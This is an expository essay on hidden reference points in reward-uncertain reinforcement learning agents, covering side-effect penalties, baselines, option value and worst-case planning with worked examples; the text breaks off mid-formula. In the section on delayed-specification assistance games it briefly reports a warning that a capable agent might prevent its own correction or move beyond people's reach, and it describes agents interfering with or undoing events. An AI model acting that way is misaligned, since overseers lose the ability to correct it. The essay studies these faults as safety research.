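# Hidden reference points in agents that are cautious because they are uncertain about the reward

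## Baselines, reward posteriors and what counts as a change

An artificial agent causes a side effect when it changes something its task did not require it to change. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, makes side effects likely because a designer has to write the reward and nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One is to pick a baseline, meaning a state, a course of events or a way of behaving from which to measure change, and penalise the agent for departing from it. The other is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it acts carefully wherever their wishes might matter. The uncertain agent seems not to need a baseline, but whether it relies on a hidden one is an open question.

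A household robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. *Actions* are what the robot can do, such as stepping forward or staying put, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the value of a plan is the sum of those numbers along the way. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for reaching the far door and subtracts 1 for each step. The straight path takes four steps and goes through the vase, while the path around it takes six. The robot earns 6 points by breaking the vase and 4 by sparing it, so it breaks the vase.

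### Charging the agent for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices inside such a charge: the baseline, and a measure of distance from it. At each step the agent receives

total reward = task reward − λ × (distance of the current state from the baseline)

where λ (lambda) sets how many points of task reward a unit of change costs. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 1, and the robot pays for it once, the robot takes the long way round as soon as λ passes 2. A price is more flexible than a ban. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, so an agent under an absolute rule against irreversible acts could never cook one, whereas a large enough task reward outweighs a penalty. Finding the right price is awkward, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans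 (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well when nothing moves except the robot. When other people are present, it gives the agent a reason to stop them from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Eating the dish is irreversible, and under two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt before the diner could reach it. This is *interference*, which means departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than the task.

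The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats in that imagined world too, so the agent has no reason to take the dish. But this baseline can cause a different fault. In another simulation, a vase rides a belt towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt. Researchers use the term *offsetting* when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions, which here included the rescue that was the purpose of its task.

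The *stepwise-inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, compared the three baselines using the same penalty method in five small simulated worlds, each testing for a different fault. With the stepwise-inaction baseline, the agent passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, it failed the test for offsetting. With the starting-state baseline, it failed the test for interference and another about letting people switch it off.

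Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands the breakage has become part of the baseline. Designers therefore simulate the future with and without the action and compare the results. Even then, the agent may still have no incentive to prevent damage that its action will cause. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what happens by default, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door, although the household would want this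 kind of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow both the good and the bad kinds of offsetting or rule out both.

According to Turner, the choice matters so much because each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is a good baseline if someone had already arranged things to suit people before the agent arrived. Inaction is a good one if processes already under way will do this, and stepwise inaction is a good one if those processes, people included, keep readjusting to what the agent does. On this reading, a baseline stands in for a belief about what people want. Lindner and colleagues interpret λ similarly, with the penalty encoding prior knowledge and λ controlling how far the agent should move away from it. If a baseline is only a stand-in for such a belief, a designer might as well have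 the agent reason directly about what people want.

### Acting on a reward posterior

Such an agent starts with a *reward prior*, which gives a probability to each reward function that people might turn out to have. It then takes in evidence about their wishes. The probabilities it ends up with are the *reward posterior*. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form, which is Bayes' rule:

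P(reward function | evidence) = P(evidence | reward function) × P(reward function) / P(evidence)

Their evidence is a record of an expert's actions. To compute how probable those actions are under a given reward function, they assume that the expert usually picks actions with high long-run value but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, at a rate set by a constant that represents the expert's reliability. Other kinds of evidence can also be used. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of the one the designer intended, and other researchers have used the state in which people left a room.

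In the vase example, suppose the evidence leaves the robot with a 90% probability that nobody cares about the vase and a 10% probability that breaking it reduces the reward by 10 points. Its next action depends on how it uses these probabilities.

The robot might maximise expected reward. The straight path is worth 6 if the vase does not matter and −4 if it does, for an expected reward of 5. The way round is worth 4, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that plans this way behaves as though it were certain of the average reward function. A robot certain that the vase was worth 1 point would take the same path, so representing the uncertainty has no effect on the route.

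*Worst-case planning* means choosing the plan whose lowest value across the plausible reward functions is highest. The straight path has a lowest value of −4 and the way round has 4, so the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample reward functions from the posterior and have the agent plan against the worst of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which deals with training language models on human feedback, derives one formula for a cautious reward that also covers milder versions, with averaging and worst-case planning as its limits. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the cautious reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, so a wider spread of plausible rewards for an answer lowers its score.

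Bajgar and colleagues tested another mild version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each with five short demonstrations by an expert. One agent planned with the average of its posterior. The other maximised its average value over the worst tenth of the reward functions. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 the best possible, caution lowered the score on the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9 and raised the score on the worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, so it lost more than it gained, at least with this approximate posterior. A route can also look reckless to an agent simply because the agent has too little evidence about the rewards along it. The policy that was optimal for the true reward scored −4.1 on the worst tenth, because it did not avoid squares that the expert had never visited, where the posterior still allowed for negative rewards.

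The last approach is to preserve *option value*, the worth of remaining able to pursue goals that may turn out to matter. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive it from an agent that expects to learn more. In their model, people reveal the true reward function at some later time. If the chance of this happening is p at every step, the best policy in the meantime is one that maximises, with future steps discounted,

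(1 − p) × (average reward of the state) + p × (average value the agent could attain from that state once it knew the true reward function)

Both averages are taken over the possible reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the agent's next task is to reach a randomly drawn state. A robot that has broken the vase can no longer do any task that involves it, such as putting flowers in it. If there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's job needs the vase, and that job is worth 10 points, then breaking it today loses 3 points in expectation and saves only 2. This robot is still maximising expected reward, but unlike the robot that walked straight through the vase, it expects to learn which reward applies and stands to lose by acting before then.

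Worst-case planning and option value appear to need no baseline. The penalty formula requires a state to measure from, but worst-case planning requires only plans and reward functions, and the option-value rule requires only states, reward functions and their probabilities. A designer who uses either one doesn't have to choose between comparing the room with how it looked this morning and comparing it with how it would look if the robot had stayed in its cupboard. Under worst-case planning, the robot gives up points only where the plausible reward functions disagree. It spares the vase because one of them assigns value to it, and it walks freely over the floor because none of them penalizes that. It also has no reason to take the diner's sushi if every plausible reward function rewards the diner eating it.

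### Zero, default and change

A *reference point* is whatever determines what counts as zero, as the default or as a change in a cautious agent's decision, whether or not anyone has stated it. The term is broader than "baseline", which is one part of a penalty. A designer may remove one kind of reference point and keep the others, so it helps to discuss them separately.

A reward function ranks plans, and adding the same number of points to every plan leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose we add 20 points to every plan under the reward function on which the vase matters. The way round now scores 24 and the straight path 16, so a person with those wishes would still want the robot to go round, by the same margin of 8. An agent that averages over the reward functions also keeps its choice, since the straight path still leads by 1 point overall. But the worst-case planner now takes the straight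 path and breaks the vase, because the lowest value of the straight path is 6 and the lowest value of the way round is 4. "The lowest value" is therefore meaningful only once someone has decided where zero lies on each reward function's scale.

A designer can also use a zero to judge an agent's performance without the agent using it to make decisions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value as the value the world would yield with no agent deployed, and counts any performance below it as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but not far enough to be a catastrophe, which the paper measures against a second and typically much lower value. The agent need not compute either value.

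The default is what the agent falls back on when it is being cautious, such as standing still, carrying on as before or handing control to a person. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still use a penalty with a named baseline action, and prove that their agent always takes that action once λ is high enough. Doing nothing is a mild default in a sitting room, but in a car on a winding road it means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent whose effects were measured against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

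A penalty on change also depends on which differences count as changes. Clock hands move and dust settles between any two moments, and a useful penalty ignores both. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. By mass, a small amount of poison is a smaller change than a large amount of oxygen, so the controller has a reason to choose the poison. Uncertainty about the reward does not solve this problem by itself. If none of the reward functions under consideration depends on the vase, directly or through something correlated with it, the robot cannot be unsure whether the vase matters.

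Some reference points are written into a formula and easy to find. To find others, we can vary a candidate, such as the zero of a scale, the default action or the list of features that the agent can perceive, while holding the world and people's true wishes fixed. This test is our own, not taken from the works named here. If the agent's caution changes, the candidate acts as a reference point, provided it is something that could set a zero, a default or a standard of change. Raising λ also makes an agent more cautious, but λ doesn't meet this condition because it sets how heavily a change is penalized without defining what counts as a change.

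The test is positive in the sushi restaurant. When the designer replaces the starting-state baseline with the inaction baseline, keeping the belt and the diner's hunger the same, the agent no longer takes the dish. The test can also be negative, even for a baseline that appears explicitly in the agent's objective. Turner and colleagues rewrite their option-value rule as a penalty for having less attainable value than some baseline policy would have had at the same step. The baseline policy's attainable value at each step does not depend on what the agent does, so it raises or lowers the score of every plan equally. Changing the baseline policy therefore doesn't change the agent's best behaviour, which means that, by this test, the baseline is not a reference point.

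When a candidate reference point does change the agent's caution, it is an assumption if evidence could show which setting is right, and the designer or the agent can correct it. On Turner's reading, the three standard baselines are largely assumptions, because one can find out whether people arranged a room before the robot came or rearrange it every day. If no evidence could settle the matter, the reference point is a convention, and somebody has to choose it. The zero of a reward scale is a convention. Bajgar and colleagues note that adding a constant to the values of all the actions doesn't change the probability of an expert's actions. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) contains a related result, that updated probability distributions do not determine a unique reward function until someone adopts a convention for the baseline. A robot could watch the household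 for years and learn that the way round beats the straight path by 8 points, and still have no evidence on whether the two are worth 4 and −4 or 24 and 16.

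## The view that a reward posterior needs no baseline

If a baseline stands in for a belief about what people want, an agent that already has such beliefs should not need a baseline. A change is then bad only if it is bad under some plausible reward function, and it matters in proportion to the size of the loss and the probability of that reward function. How a room looked this morning, for example, matters only as evidence of what people want. None of the works discussed here argues for this view. This section reconstructs it from their definitions and proofs, which serve other purposes.

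Turner and colleagues suggest defining a negative side effect as one that reduces the value attainable under the true, unknown reward function. "Reduces" seems to require a comparison, which an agent can make between the plans it is choosing from. The usual model of an agent that is uncertain about the reward is the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets up its game with a shared reward, a probability distribution over starting states and goals that both players know, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents such games as an alternative way to train AI assistants, and neither paper's description mentions a baseline.

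Krakovna, who has designed penalties with baselines, accepts part of the view. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure of impact that ignores what people value probably can't be useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. One example, from Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but it is a loss if somebody needed that particular water. The robot can't tell these cases apart without information about people's preferences. If it has to learn those preferences anyway, a separate penalty may look redundant. Krakovna's tentative answer was that an explicit low-impact term would make the agent's reward easier to interpret. That is a good reason for a designer to want a baseline, but it doesn't show that the agent needs one.

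### Improvements and events the agent did not cause

A penalty on change can charge an agent for doing good. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced a method that gives an agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty for an action = λ × average over the auxiliary goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

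The absolute value penalizes an action that makes the goals easier as much as one that makes them harder by the same amount, so a robot may be penalized for mending a cracked vase. An agent with a reward posterior loses only if some plausible reward function gives mended vases a lower reward than cracked ones, and it gains if others give them a higher one.

Baselines also filter out events that the agent did not cause. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. An agent that maximises expected reward does some of this filtering without a baseline. If rain will fall on the garden whatever the robot does, the rain adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice.

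The two approaches differ over events the agent could prevent. Suppose someone would have died if the agent had never been deployed. On Krakovna's account, the death is not part of the agent's impact, so the penalty gives it no reason to prevent the death. An agent with a reward posterior does have a reason, as long as the plausible reward functions value the person's life. Such intervention is not always wanted. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline policy, interfered with events around it.

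### Why a constant drops out

The central argument for the view is a short piece of algebra. Let w stand for a candidate reward function, P(w) for its probability and V(plan, w) for the value of a plan if w is the true one. The agent picks the plan with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Now add a constant c(w) to the value of every plan under w, with a different constant for each candidate if we like. The new average is

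Σ P(w) × [V(plan, w) + c(w)] = Σ P(w) × V(plan, w) + Σ P(w) × c(w)

where Σ means a sum over all the candidates. The last sum does not contain the plan. Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

This matters for baselines because c(w) can be minus the value of doing nothing. In the vase example, the straight path had an expected reward of 5 and the way round had 4. Suppose that doing nothing, which leaves the robot in its cupboard, is worth 1 point if nobody cares about the vase (90% probability) and 3 points if somebody does. A designer who scores each plan by its improvement on doing nothing subtracts 1 under the first reward function and 3 under the second, or 1.2 on average. The straight path then scores 3.8 and the way round 2.8, so the robot still takes the straight path. Subtracting the value of any other policy would also leave its choice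 unchanged.

The result also holds for an agent that learns as it acts. Different plans may produce different evidence and so different posteriors, but for every plan the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the agent's current distribution. The expected constant is therefore the same for every plan. This requires that the agent can't change which reward function is true, and that adding the constants doesn't change the probability of the evidence.

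Economists found the same structure when they studied how to combine the interests of different people. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) consider a planner who ranks states of society using each person's utility function. They require the ranking to stay the same when the zero of each person's utility is moved separately, provided that everyone's utility has the same unit. They also require that the planner prefer x to y if somebody does and nobody prefers y, that the ranking of two states depend only on people's utilities in those states, and that people's names not matter. Together, these conditions imply that the planner ranks states by the sum of everyone's utilities. An uncertain agent has candidate reward functions in place of people, and it weights them by probability instead of equally.

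Few other rules are unaffected by separate choices of zero. The principle that gives priority to the worst-off person is affected, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list worst-case planning among the rules that fail the same requirement in decisions under uncertainty. The algebra also takes the probabilities as given. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) shows that if an agent has no basis for the probabilities and spreads them equally, counting one hypothesis as two can reverse its choice.

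### A game in which people reveal the reward later

The option-value rule from the first section comes from a model that Turner and colleagues call a *delayed specification assistance game*. The assistant begins with only a distribution over reward functions. At a random time t, the human announces the true one. Until then the human does nothing, and the assistant has no other way to learn about the reward. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver with no passenger, who waits within easy reach of many likely customers, and to the staff of an empty restaurant, who get ready without knowing what customers will order.

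Once the human has made the announcement, the assistant simply follows the best policy for the announced reward. What remains is to decide how it should act beforehand, which the paper calls the *prefix policy*. Theorem 2.7 divides the value of a prefix policy into two parts. Without the paper's normalising factors, and with later steps discounted, it reads

value of a prefix policy = expected total of average rewards before time t + expected value attainable from the state at time t

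The proof of the theorem splits the stream of rewards at time t. Before then, the agent's actions can't depend on which reward function is true, so the proof can replace each state's reward with its average over the possible reward functions. From then on, the agent earns the most that the true reward function allows from its state at time t. The first part of the formula makes the agent do what looks best on average, and the second makes it keep its options open.

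The timing of the announcement determines how much each part counts. If the announcement is put off indefinitely, the best the agent can do is maximise average reward, like the robot that walked through the vase. If it comes at the very start, every prefix policy is equally good because the agent never uses it. A designer who expects to correct the agent at around step 10 can assume a constant chance of 1 in 10 at every step. By Theorem 2.9, the agent can then plan with a single fixed reward for each state, which is the option-value rule. This makes planning much more practical, because planning problems with hidden information are in general very hard to solve computationally.

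The game leaves out the danger that an agent will delay or prevent its own correction, because nothing the assistant does affects the announcement time. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent with more power to pursue its present objective might use that power to prevent correction, or might wander too far away for people to reach it.

Proposition 3.3 rewrites the option-value rule as a penalty with a baseline policy. It states that a prefix policy solves the game if it is optimal for the following reward at each step, where p is the chance of an announcement per step:

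average reward of the current state − p/(1 − p) × (average value attainable at this step under a baseline policy − average value attainable from the current state)

Here p/(1 − p) corresponds to λ. The choice of baseline policy does not affect the agent's best behaviour, because the proof introduces the baseline by subtracting a constant. The proof takes the discounted total the agent maximises under the option-value rule, subtracts p times the discounted total of the values attainable along the baseline policy's path, and divides the result by 1 − p. The subtracted term is constant because that path starts in the initial state and follows the baseline policy throughout, whatever the agent does.

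### When the baseline stops cancelling

The cancellation depends on using the plain difference between the two attainable values. Many penalties instead take the absolute value of the difference or count only losses. Both rules treat positive and negative values differently, and the baseline determines the sign of a plan's difference.

In a small invented example, each of the robot's routes is a single step, with an average reward of 6 for the straight path and 4 for the way round. Afterwards, the robot can attain 7 points if it has broken the vase and 10 if it has not. The value of p is 1/2, so the multiplier is 1. The designer considers two baseline policies in the same room. Standing still would leave 10 points attainable, and moving at random would leave 4.

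| How the penalty treats the difference | Baseline of standing still | Baseline of blundering about |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | straight 3, round 4 | straight 9, round 10 |
| Losses only | straight 3, round 4 | straight 6, round 4 |
| Absolute value | straight 3, round 4 | straight 3, round −2 |

With the plain difference, the robot goes around the vase under either baseline, by a margin of 1. With the other rules, it breaks the vase only under the blundering baseline. When only losses count, even a robot that breaks the vase does better than that baseline, so it incurs no penalty. The absolute value penalizes the robot more for leaving the room in good order than for breaking the vase.

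A designer may have good reasons for using such a rule. *Be Considerate* (2021) begins with an agent that earns extra reward when other agents can expect better futures. This version needs no baseline, but it encourages the agent to go out of its way to help, and a designer may want an agent that merely avoids harm. So the paper caps the credit for each possible value function at its value in the starting state, which means the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better. The cap turns the starting state into a baseline. The paper notes that even with the cap, the agent might cause negative side effects and do just enough good to balance them.

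Even when the baseline is simply subtracted, it cancels only if it does not depend on the agent's actions. Proposition 3.3 therefore makes the inaction baseline redundant, and the same argument applies to the starting state, which is also fixed in advance. The argument does not apply to stepwise inaction, the baseline that passed all five of Turner's tests, because that baseline depends on the agent's own earlier actions. The amount subtracted then differs from plan to plan and can change how the plans rank.

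### Two gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues also used the game to evaluate an existing method. They tested it in two small grid worlds where an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends on a goal square. In one, called Options, the quickest route pushes a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In the other, called Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them. They tested one agent that maximised only the goal reward and another that used attainable utility preservation (the 2019 method with the absolute value) with 20 random auxiliary goals.

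Each episode lasted 20 steps, with a hypothetical human correction at step 10. An agent's score was the true reward it collected in the first 10 steps plus the discounted value it could attain from its state at that point. Neither agent saw the true reward function. The broadest comparison used 1,000 true reward functions, each generated by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

In Options, the cautious agent scored higher on 780 of the 1,000 reward functions. Across all 1,000, its average gain was 15.59 points and its median gain was 10.27. In Damage, it scored higher on only 493, with an average gain of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. So in Damage, caution slightly lowered the score for a typical reward function, and the positive average came from a small number of large gains. According to the paper, the reason the two worlds differ is unknown.

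Another test used a reward function that gives 1 point for the goal and takes away 2 for the side effect. The cautious agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. Leads this large probably reflect the scoring, because a permanent loss of 2 points per step adds up to 500 at the paper's discount rate. When the sign of this reward function was reversed, so that it favoured the side effect, the cautious agent trailed by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. It had kept the ability to serve either goal after a correction.

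These results support using the game to grade caution, but they give little evidence about whether an uncertain agent can do without a baseline. The cautious agent had no reward posterior, and its penalty compared every action with doing nothing. Its auxiliary goals also came from the same kind of random draw as the 1,000 test rewards, which may have helped it. A further run without the absolute value produced the same policies. As written, however, the formula for this version penalizes the agent for gaining attainable value and rewards it for losing some, the reverse of Proposition 3.3. The matching policies therefore don't show that the baseline had dropped out.

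The authors don't claim to have made baselines unnecessary. They had not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their game, and they call choosing a baseline, and how to treat the difference from it, "more of an art than a science". They also consider the distribution over reward functions hard to specify, and think existing penalties produce behaviour that is reasonably insensitive to it. That would be a practical reason to keep using those penalties.

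### Changing the unit of one reward function

Multiplying a candidate reward function by a positive constant can change which plan has the highest expected reward, although adding a constant cannot. Suppose that reward function R1 scores plan a 1 point above plan b, R2 scores b 2 points above a, and the two functions are equally probable. Plan b then has the higher expected reward by half a point. If we multiply R1 by 3, it still ranks every plan in the same order, but it now scores a 3 points above b, so a has the higher expected reward by half a point.

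Evidence about people's choices may not determine the unit of reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that in the usual model of noisy choice, multiplying the reward has the same effect as changing the constant that represents the person's reliability. The same choices could come from a careful person with little at stake or a careless person with a lot at stake. The agent therefore has to assume how reliable the person is in order to infer the unit.

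The agent can't simply refuse to compare units across reward functions. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if each person's utility may have its own unit, the only rules that meet their basic conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. The corresponding agent would follow a single reward function and use the others only to break ties.

A defender of the view can answer that a unit is not a baseline because, like λ, it sets how much something counts without defining a zero, a default or a change. That is correct, but a common way to choose units uses a baseline. The designer rescales each reward function so that doing nothing scores 0 and the best plan scores 1. In the original example, let R1 give 1 point to a and 0 to b, and let R2 give 0 to a and 2 to b. If doing nothing is worth −3 under R1 and 0 under R2, then after rescaling a scores only 0.25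 more than b under R1, while b scores 1 more than a under R2, and the agent picks b. If doing nothing is worth 0 under R1 and −6 under R2, the margins swap and the agent picks a. If the designer had only subtracted the value of doing nothing, it would have cancelled, but rescaling also uses it to set the unit, so it determines which plan the agent picks.

### Plans that take different amounts of time

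The other limit concerns rewards that accumulate step by step. Adding a constant to the reward for each step adds that constant times the number of steps to a plan's value. This amount is the same for every plan if they all last equally long, but it differs between plans if the agent can finish early or carry on.

The straight path past the vase takes four steps and the way round takes six. If we add 1 point per step to every reward function and end the episode at the door, the total for the straight path rises from 5 to 9 and the total for the way round rises from 4 to 10. The robot now goes round, although nobody's preferences about the vase have changed. If the episode instead lasts ten steps on either route, and the robot keeps collecting the extra point while it waits at the door, the totals are 15 and 14 and the robot takes the straight path again. This problem did not arise in the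 gridworld tests because their episodes continued after the agent reached the goal.

The effect can reverse what an agent should do. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, isolates the effect in a world of three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep moving in the version where every reward is +1 and end the episode in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm that always learns negative rewards will do well in the second version even if it has learned nothing about the task.

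The problem arises because everything after the end gets a reward of zero. If the constant also applied to the time after the robot stopped, all plans would gain equally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar fix, in which the finished episode continues indefinitely in its final state with a reward of 0 at each step. All episodes then last equally long, and the learned rewards can be measured against that fixed 0. The 0 is a reference point, because it determines whether one more step of activity counts as a gain or a loss.

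Whether people's choices can reveal the right level depends on how the agent interprets them. Researchers usually assume that someone comparing two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with more total reward. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes both totals equally, and Knox and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind may fail to identify the best policy. They propose that people instead prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. If a constant changed whether stopping was best, it would then change people's preferences too, and the agent could detect it with enough comparisons. This assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely where people have less expertise.

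## The view that caution brings the baseline back

As the previous section showed, the constant drops out when an agent averages over its candidate reward functions. But a cautious agent usually treats disagreement among those functions as a reason for care, and the constant can then determine what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote "Rewards need a reference point" in the appendix to their paper, after meeting this problem when they built a cautious planner to go with inverse reward design.

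### Planning against the worst candidate

They rejected maximising expected reward because, as the first section explained, it amounts to planning with the average reward function. This follows from the way they write a plan's reward, as w · φ(plan). Here φ(plan) counts how much of each feature the plan collects, such as steps on grass or steps on dirt, and w holds a weight for each feature. Averaging over the posterior gives

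Σ P(w) × [w · φ(plan)] = [Σ P(w) × w] · φ(plan)

The right-hand side is the plan's reward under a single set of weights, the mean. The objection is fair for an agent that will learn nothing more about people's wishes. It is weaker against the assistant in Turner and colleagues' game. That assistant also averages, but it keeps its options open because it expects a correction.

For planning against the worst of a sample of weights instead, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two formulas:

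per trajectory: choose the plan that maximises min over w of [w · φ(plan)]

per time step: choose the plan that maximises Σ over steps of {min over w of [w · φ(state at that step)]}

The per-step formula is more pessimistic than the per-trajectory formula because a different set of weights can be the worst one at each step. Suppose a path crosses one square of gravel and one of sand. One candidate set of weights scores gravel −1 and sand 3, and another scores gravel 3 and sand −1. The path is worth 2 under either candidate, so the per-trajectory formula gives it 2. The per-step formula gives it −1 for the gravel and −1 for the sand, a total of −2. A robot that could stay where it was for 0 points would take the path under the per-trajectory formula but not under the per-step formula.

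Both formulas depend on where zero lies, as worst-case planning did in the vase example, and here the features determine it. Adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the features of every plan adds w · φ₀ to its reward, which is the same for all plans but varies with the candidate w. In the appendix's illustration, a robot chooses between two actions, and the features are shifted so that those of the second action are all zero. The second action then scores 0 whatever the weights are. The first action's worst-case score is above 0 only if it scores higher than the second under every sampled set of weights, so the robot chooses the second action if even one sample ranks it higher. If the shift had instead set the first action's features to zero, the robot would choose the second action only if it scored higher under every sample.

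Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable because the zeros in a feature encoding are typically arbitrary. They fix it by subtracting an *offset* from each candidate's score, so that the planner compares a plan's reward with the reward of a reference point under the same weights. The designer then has to choose the reference point.

### Three options and five zeros

In an invented example, a robot can take a new route, take a known route or stay put. It has two hypotheses about the reward. Under hypothesis 1, the new route is worth 5 points, the known route 3 and staying put 4. Under hypothesis 2, the new route is worth 1 point, the known route 2 and staying put 0.

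With no offset, the new route's lowest value is 1, the known route's is 2 and staying put's is 0, so the worst-case planner takes the known route. If staying put is instead set to zero under both hypotheses, we subtract 4 from every value under hypothesis 1 and 0 from every value under hypothesis 2. The new route then scores 5 − 4 = 1 under hypothesis 1 and 1 − 0 = 1 under hypothesis 2. The known route scores 3 − 4 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, so its lowest score is −1, and the robot takes the new route. The table does the same for other choices of zero. The last row subtracts the value of the best option under each hypothesis, so each score is minus the *regret*, the amount by which an option falls short of the best one. With those scores, the worst-case planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

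| What scores zero | Subtracted under 1 and 2 | New route | Known route | Staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0 and 0 | 5 and 1, worst 1 | 3 and 2, worst 2 | 4 and 0, worst 0 | Known route |
| Known route | 3 and 2 | 2 and −1, worst −1 | 0 and 0, worst 0 | 1 and −2, worst −2 | Known route |
| New route | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0, worst 0 | −2 and 1, worst −2 | −1 and −1, worst −1 | New route |
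| Staying put | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1, worst 1 | −1 and 2, worst −1 | 0 and 0, worst 0 | New route |
| Best option under each hypothesis | 5 and 2 | 0 and −1, worst −1 | −2 and 0, worst −2 | −1 and −2, worst −2 | New route |

People's wishes are the same in every row. Only the zero changes, and this changes which choice the robot treats as cautious, so the zero is a reference point by the test in the first section. An agent that gives the hypotheses equal probability and maximises expected reward takes the new route in every row, because that route scores half a point more than the known route on average.

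The robot's choice between the two routes depends only on how much more the offset removes under hypothesis 1 than under hypothesis 2. If this gap is below 2 points, the robot takes the known route, and if it is above 2, the robot takes the new one. The gaps in the table are 0, 1, 4, 4 and 3. The robot never stays put, whatever the gap, because the new route beats staying put by a point under both hypotheses. A designer who names inaction as the reference therefore doesn't commit the robot to inaction, since the robot leaves its default as soon as some option is better under every hypothesis.

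In some worst-case problems, the possible rewards already share a zero, so nobody has to choose one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introductory text, describes a decision maker who knows only that the rewards belong to some set and who maximises the lowest return over that set. The formulation takes the numbers in the set as given. If they are profits in euros, zero means the same thing throughout the set, and the planner needs no offset. An agent that has inferred its candidate rewards from people's behaviour has no guarantee that zero means the same thing in each of them.

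### What each offset makes the default

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied three offsets. One gives the initial state a reward of zero under every set of weights. When the posterior gives little information about which way to go, any move lowers the reward under at least one candidate reward function, so the robot stays in place or tries to. This resembles the starting-state baseline from the first section, except that the planner still ignores changes that don't lower the reward under any candidate.

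Another offset uses the training environment. The designers compute the average features the agent would collect there by maximising the proxy reward, and they give those features a reward of zero. The default is then to keep collecting the mix of terrain the agent would have met in training. If a robot starts on an unfamiliar surface with familiar ground nearby, this offset gives it a reason to leave, while the initial-state offset gives it a reason to stay.

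The remaining offset is the log normalising constant:

c(w) = log ∫ exp[w · φ(trajectory)] d(trajectory)

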